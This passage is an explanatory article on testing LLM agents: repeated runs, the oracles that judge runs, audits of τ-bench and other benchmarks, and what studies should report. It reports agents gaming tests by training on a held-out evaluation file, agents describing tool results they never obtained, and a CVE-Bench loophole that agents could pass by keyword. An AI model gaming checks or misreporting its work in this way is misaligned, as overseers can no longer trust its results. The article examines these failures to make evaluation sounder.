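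Developers can also repeat some tasks more than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes that halving the error takes about four times as many runs if every task is repeated equally. Its method predicts which tasks' results vary most and repeats those more, which reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average. For the shop, a sensible plan is to run every test once or twice after a change, then use the remaining budget to repeat tests whose result changed and those where a mistake is expensive, such as refunds.

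The share of tasks needed to compare agents varies between benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed agent comparisons with fewer tasks. A quarter of the tasks was enough for τ-bench, but it took 90% for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used.

### Why rare harmful calls escape

Suppose the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer once in 10,000 conversations. The developers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once. SpecOps cost 73 cents per test, and at that price the runs would cost about $22,000 for each new version. A shop with 50,000 conversations a month would make about five such refunds a month.

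Tests can also miss much more common faults. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs (3.2%) broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation. At that rate, a developer would see no violation 72% of the time with ten runs and 38% of the time with 30. The ten runs that broke the rules included the seven highest scores, so anybody who kept the best result without checking for violations would probably have picked one of them.

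Repeating a test doesn't help if the test never creates the situation that causes the fault. If the agent confuses two customers only when they share a surname, no number of runs with one customer in the database will reveal the problem. It is better to change the request or the data, or to inject the fault deliberately. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes using each result to shift the test budget towards scenarios where failures are both likely and serious.

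Testers can also estimate the probability of rare events from less rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each request in a set of, for example, 1,000 is to produce a harmful output, even if that probability is tiny. It then measures how quickly the risk grows from the worst 1% of requests to the worst 0.1%, and extends the trend to the worst request in 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to which requests are tested, and they assume that requests in real use resemble those in the test.

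A limit in the harness guards against the worst outcomes more dependably than any number of test runs. Code that blocks refunds above the order's price, or to anyone but the original buyer, works even if the agent never attempted such a refund in testing.

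## How do tests decide whether a run was correct?

Repeating a test averages out chance, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the oracle, the check that decides whether a run was correct, because every repeat uses the same one. One request to an agent can also have many good outcomes, so the oracle has to accept a range of runs. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued". An oracle can fail a correct run, which wastes a developer's time, or pass a faulty one, which lets the fault reach customers.

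| Oracle | How it works | Correct runs it may fail | Faulty runs it may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | Compares the agent's tool calls with a prepared list | Another valid order of steps, or different wording in a free-text value | The expected call to a tool that does the wrong thing |
| Final state | Compares the database after the run with a prepared end state | A good outcome that nobody listed | A harmful step or false message that leaves the database unchanged |
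| Rules over the trace | Requires some events and forbids others | A good route that the author of the rules didn't foresee | Any fault that no rule covers |
| Model judge | A language model reads the run and gives a verdict | An answer that the judge misreads or holds to too strict a standard | A plausible answer that the judge has no means of checking |

The mug refund, in which the customer gets 25 cents instead of 25 dollars, can pass all four.

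| Oracle | A version that passes the faulty refund | A version that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | Expects order 1182 and the amount 25 | Expects order 1182 and the amount 2500 |
| Final state | Creates the expected database by running the tool with 25 | Expects a refund of 25.00 dollars at the payment service |
| Rules over the trace | Requires one refund, and the same number in the call and the reply | Requires the money refunded to equal the price paid |
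| Model judge | Reads the conversation and the tool calls | Also reads the payment service's record |

The versions of the test that pass the refund take their expected result from the same incomplete description that misled the agent. The versions that catch the error take it from what the customer should receive, or from someone who knows the unit. Switching to another type of oracle would help the shop only if the source of the expected result also changed.

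### How often are the verdicts wrong?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) compared the official verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with those of experts who read the complete traces.

| Benchmark | Oracle | Verdicts checked | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final state and statements about the conversation | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the answer against a list of claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
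| BFCL v4 | Expected calls and the state of simulated services | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

We can't rank the oracles by these rates, because the tasks differ and each benchmark used only one agent model. An error rate also doesn't show how far a score is off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On τ²-bench, eight of the errors were correct runs marked as failures and three were faulty runs marked as passes, so the official score was only about 4.5 points too low.

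### Matching the expected calls

Comparing an agent's tool calls with the expected calls takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. It works best when a request has only one correct call. BFCL, a leaderboard for tool calling, uses this method and also compares the state of simulated services with the expected state. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that BFCL failed some correct runs over punctuation or irrelevant fields. It also stopped some runs before the agent could correct a mistake.

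The list of expected calls can itself be wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined a benchmark with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 360 of 945 checkable tasks, the expected calls contradicted the request. In some of these, the program that generated the tasks had picked one value at random for the request and another for the expected call. Agents averaged 27.5% when scored against the expected calls, and 46.8% when scored against correct calls that Gurram derived from the requests.

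The opposite error occurs when a call is right but has no effect. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated health records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that its tool reports every write as executed, although no code performs one. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent receives no hint of it. The grader relies on the agent's request and the tool's success message. The published success rates for writes, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure whether the requests had the right content. That is a legitimate measure, but a developer who copied the design to test a live system would miss every write that failed silently.

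### Comparing the final state

τ-bench, released in 2024, introduced the comparison of final states for agents that talk to customers. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records while following a written company policy. When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the database with a target state. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain certain text, such as a price.

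The agent can take any route to the target, and extra lookups do no harm because they leave the database unchanged. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of actions in each run with the number in a reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changes data reduced the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for other actions. The paper's conclusion that changes to data are the decisive steps is plausible, but part of the difference arises because lookups mostly don't affect the oracle's result.

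A target state is a weak test when the right outcome is no change. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. The test doesn't distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that reads the policy and explains the refusal. The second agent deserves its pass, so real agents' airline scores aren't necessarily 38 points too high.

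Checking for required text also causes errors. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the test required "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

Comparing databases can also miss a fault in a tool. τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, gets the target state for its airline tasks by running the reference actions on a copy of the database. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that its tool for cancelling a reservation never releases the seats. The reference run and the agent's run use the same tool, so the seats stay taken in both databases and the fault causes no mismatch.

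In the telecom tasks, the tool that adds mobile data should reject requests for a suspended line, but that check had been disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs that suspend a line, add data and then resume the line. The benchmark passed every run with the faulty tool and failed every run with a repaired one. None of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, so the fault may never have affected a published score.

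Developers can make a final-state check stricter without prescribing the steps the agent takes. For their business tasks, Li and colleagues specify which records should change, which must stay the same and what the agent has to tell the user.

### What audits found in τ-bench's tasks

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and found errors in some answer keys. One retail key included exchanging a product for the identical option, which the shop's policy forbids. One airline key included a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. Other tasks were ambiguous. In one, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file. They judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. They estimate that such problems limited scores to roughly 70% on the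 airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

Their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, changed the scores considerably.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks but first on the corrected ones. The original scores were within six points of each other, a difference too small to measure reliably with three runs of 50 tasks. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 led Qwen3 by 20 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The corrections also added detail to the customers' instructions, so scores may have risen partly because the tasks became easier.

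Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's original airline set, and Princeton HAL offers the other 26 as a clean subset. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, the maintainers have since released τ³-bench with more than 75 task fixes. The 2024 repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. A "τ-bench score" can therefore refer to several different tests.

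τ-bench is not unusually bad. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. Seven, not all the same ones, had oracles that misjudged outcomes. Some errors lowered scores. In OSWorld, which tests agents on a computer desktop, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, and one agent's score on those tasks was 28 points too low.

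### Checking rules over the trace

Rules can check steps that don't change the final state. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox scores 1,032 scenarios by whether the agent reaches set milestones and avoids forbidden events. For the shop, a milestone could be reading the order before refunding it, and a forbidden event could be opening another customer's record.

Gurram's oracle also relies on the trace. It requires that the right tools ran with the right arguments, that any requested change took place, and that the values in the answer came from the correct tool results. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.6% under these rules and 63.4% under a simple text comparison, which accepted answers that shared words with a reference, such as the name of a city. No tool ran in 94% of the runs, partly because the harness ignored a tool call if the model wrote a final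 answer in the same message.

Rules can miss errors or raise false alarms in cases their author did not foresee. One of Gurram's rules is meant to detect agents that report a tool's result without having run any tool. On 734 runs without a tool call, 96.4% of the rule's alarms matched a model judge's labels, but the rule found only 66.3% of the cases the judge had labelled. Nobody has yet checked these labels by hand. Another rule blocked any answer containing a number that no tool had returned, but list numbering and parts of dates also triggered it.

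A loose rule can inflate a score. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, counted the word SLEEP in a database log as proof of one type of attack. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised measured performance by 32.5%. ToolFuzz reports a fault only when several rules fail, which reduces false alarms but misses more faults.

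### Asking a model to judge

A model judge receives the request, some or all of the run, and usually a list of criteria or a reference answer. It can accept wordings that nobody listed in advance, so it is useful for judging things like whether an agent explained a refusal clearly.

To measure how well judges agree with people, Gurram had three annotators label 100 runs in which the first tool call contained a deliberately wrong argument. The table gives Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement).

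| Judge | Kappa with the annotators' majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 |
| Majority of the three | 0.41 |
| 17 combinations of judge and prompt | 0.21 to 0.72 |
| Text comparison | −0.01 |

Gurram wrote the best prompt after inspecting these 100 runs, so 0.72 is probably too high. The judges are old models, and a current one might do better, but it would still lack the necessary evidence. For example, the reference for a weather question was a phrase such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the temperature.

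The annotators had the same references and made the same kind of mistake. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (a version for three raters). But in 18 runs, their majority disagreed with Gurram's rules. The recomputed tool results supported the rules in 16 of these runs and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. Agreement among annotators therefore isn't enough to make their labels a good standard for a judge.

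A judge's standard can also change between runs. In LiveMCPBench, a model writes new criteria for each task in every run, and a judge applies them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on the benchmark's 95 tasks and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, slightly more than the 4.7 points expected if every task were an independent draw with a 69% chance of success. Some of that variation comes from the agent, and judging one set of saved traces repeatedly would show how much comes from the judge.

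Vaghasiya and colleagues propose using code to settle factual questions. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, code first checks whether the required changes took place. A judge then assesses matters such as tone, but cannot overrule a failed check. The verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and the other 19 were all correct runs that Tool-Veritas failed. This is promising, although the researchers tested their own design on their own tasks. Tool-Veritas passed none of the runs the experts rated as faulty, but there were only 55 of these, so the true share of faulty runs that it would pass could still be about 5%.

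### What oracle errors do to a comparison

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and the oracle fails a share a of correct runs and passes a share b of faulty ones. The measured success rate is then

measured rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

A test may fail a fraction a of correct runs and pass a fraction b of incorrect ones. If a and b are the same for two versions of the agent, the measured difference in their success rates is (1 − a − b) times the true difference. With a at 10% and b at 20%, a true fall from 95% to 85% is measured as a fall from 86.5% to 79.5%. Detecting it takes about 350 runs of each version, compared with about 110 if the test made no errors.

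Gurram's main experiment shows how large this effect can be. In each of 1,085 pairs of runs, the second run differed from the first only in one wrong argument, which Gurram inserted into the first tool call.

| Oracle | Rise in the error rate after the wrong argument |
|---|---|
| Rules over the trace | 22.0 points |
| Majority of three model judges | 2.5 points |
| Text comparison | −3.2 points |

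An earlier version of the paper relied on the judges and reported a rise of 3.4 points in a larger set of runs. A reader could have concluded that wrong arguments hardly matter. The formula can't correct such a result, because a judge's errors may differ between the two conditions. For DeepSeek-V3, the judges found 6.3 points fewer errors with the wrong argument, while the rules found 32.6 points more.

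### Finding the step that went wrong

Huo and colleagues separate three questions: whether an agent failed, why it failed, and when the failure became inevitable. An oracle that works well for the first question can be useless for the other two. A final-state check of the refund shows that $24.75 is missing, but not whether the agent, the harness or the tool caused the loss.

Existing evidence suggests that locating a failure is harder than noticing it. Five reviewers checked every automatically assigned safety label in *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 agent runs. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict in only five runs, but concluded that the more detailed labels still needed human review. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to disagree. In SSCBench, the best general-purpose method pinpointed the first faulty use in only about half the runs.

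Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because it is unclear what should count as that step. Cuadron and colleagues compare a failed run with a successful one and mark the earliest action that differs. That action may be a harmless lookup, with the real mistake five steps later. Replacing the suspected step and continuing the run several times would test whether that step caused the failure.

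Definitions can also guarantee a result. Gurram withdrew an earlier analysis of how errors spread from one stage of a run to the next. The analysis counted an error as affecting the run only if the final answer was wrong, so the measured rate at which such errors led to wrong answers had to be 100%.

In the mug run, the first wrong action is the call with 25, but its cause is the tool description, which the model received before the first step.

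### What a study should report

A detection rate is the share of faulty runs that a method flags. To check it, a reader needs to know how many runs were faulty, how many of those the method flagged, and how the faulty runs were identified without using the method itself. The reader also needs to know how many runs were correct and how many of those the method flagged, because a method that flags every run has a perfect detection rate.

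Bellibatlu and colleagues give an unusually full account of their checker, which compares tools with their descriptions. When they inserted faults, all 25 of its flags were correct, but it missed most of the faults. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, a rule covered the fault but no test input triggered it. The checker also flagged two of five negative controls, which had no inserted fault. On τ²-bench, 96 of 180 rule checks produced no verdict, and the checker would have looked far more thorough if the paper had left those out.

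Two simple checks make an oracle's results easier to trust. One is to report the score of an agent that does nothing, which would have immediately exposed the 38% score on τ-bench. The other is to test the experimental setup itself. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which the researchers replayed every recorded tool call from 10,881 traces and reproduced all the results.

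Test reports also need to include the settings. *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering* (Li and Storhaug, 2026) examined 18 recent papers on software engineering agents and found that all named their models but only a few gave the exact version. It recommends publishing the prompts, the randomness setting, the model version and the traces, or at least summaries of the traces. If a model judges the runs, the same details are needed for that model, along with its judging criteria and the benchmark version.

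A study should also state where its faulty runs came from, because a detection rate measured on inserted faults may not hold for the faults that customers encounter. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 355 papers and found many controlled evaluations but little evidence from sustained operation.

Complete traces let other researchers apply a better oracle later. Gurram could correct the earlier result because 20,910 of the stored runs still had their full logs. Gurram had to leave another 12,673 runs out of the comparison because only their final answers and step counts had survived.
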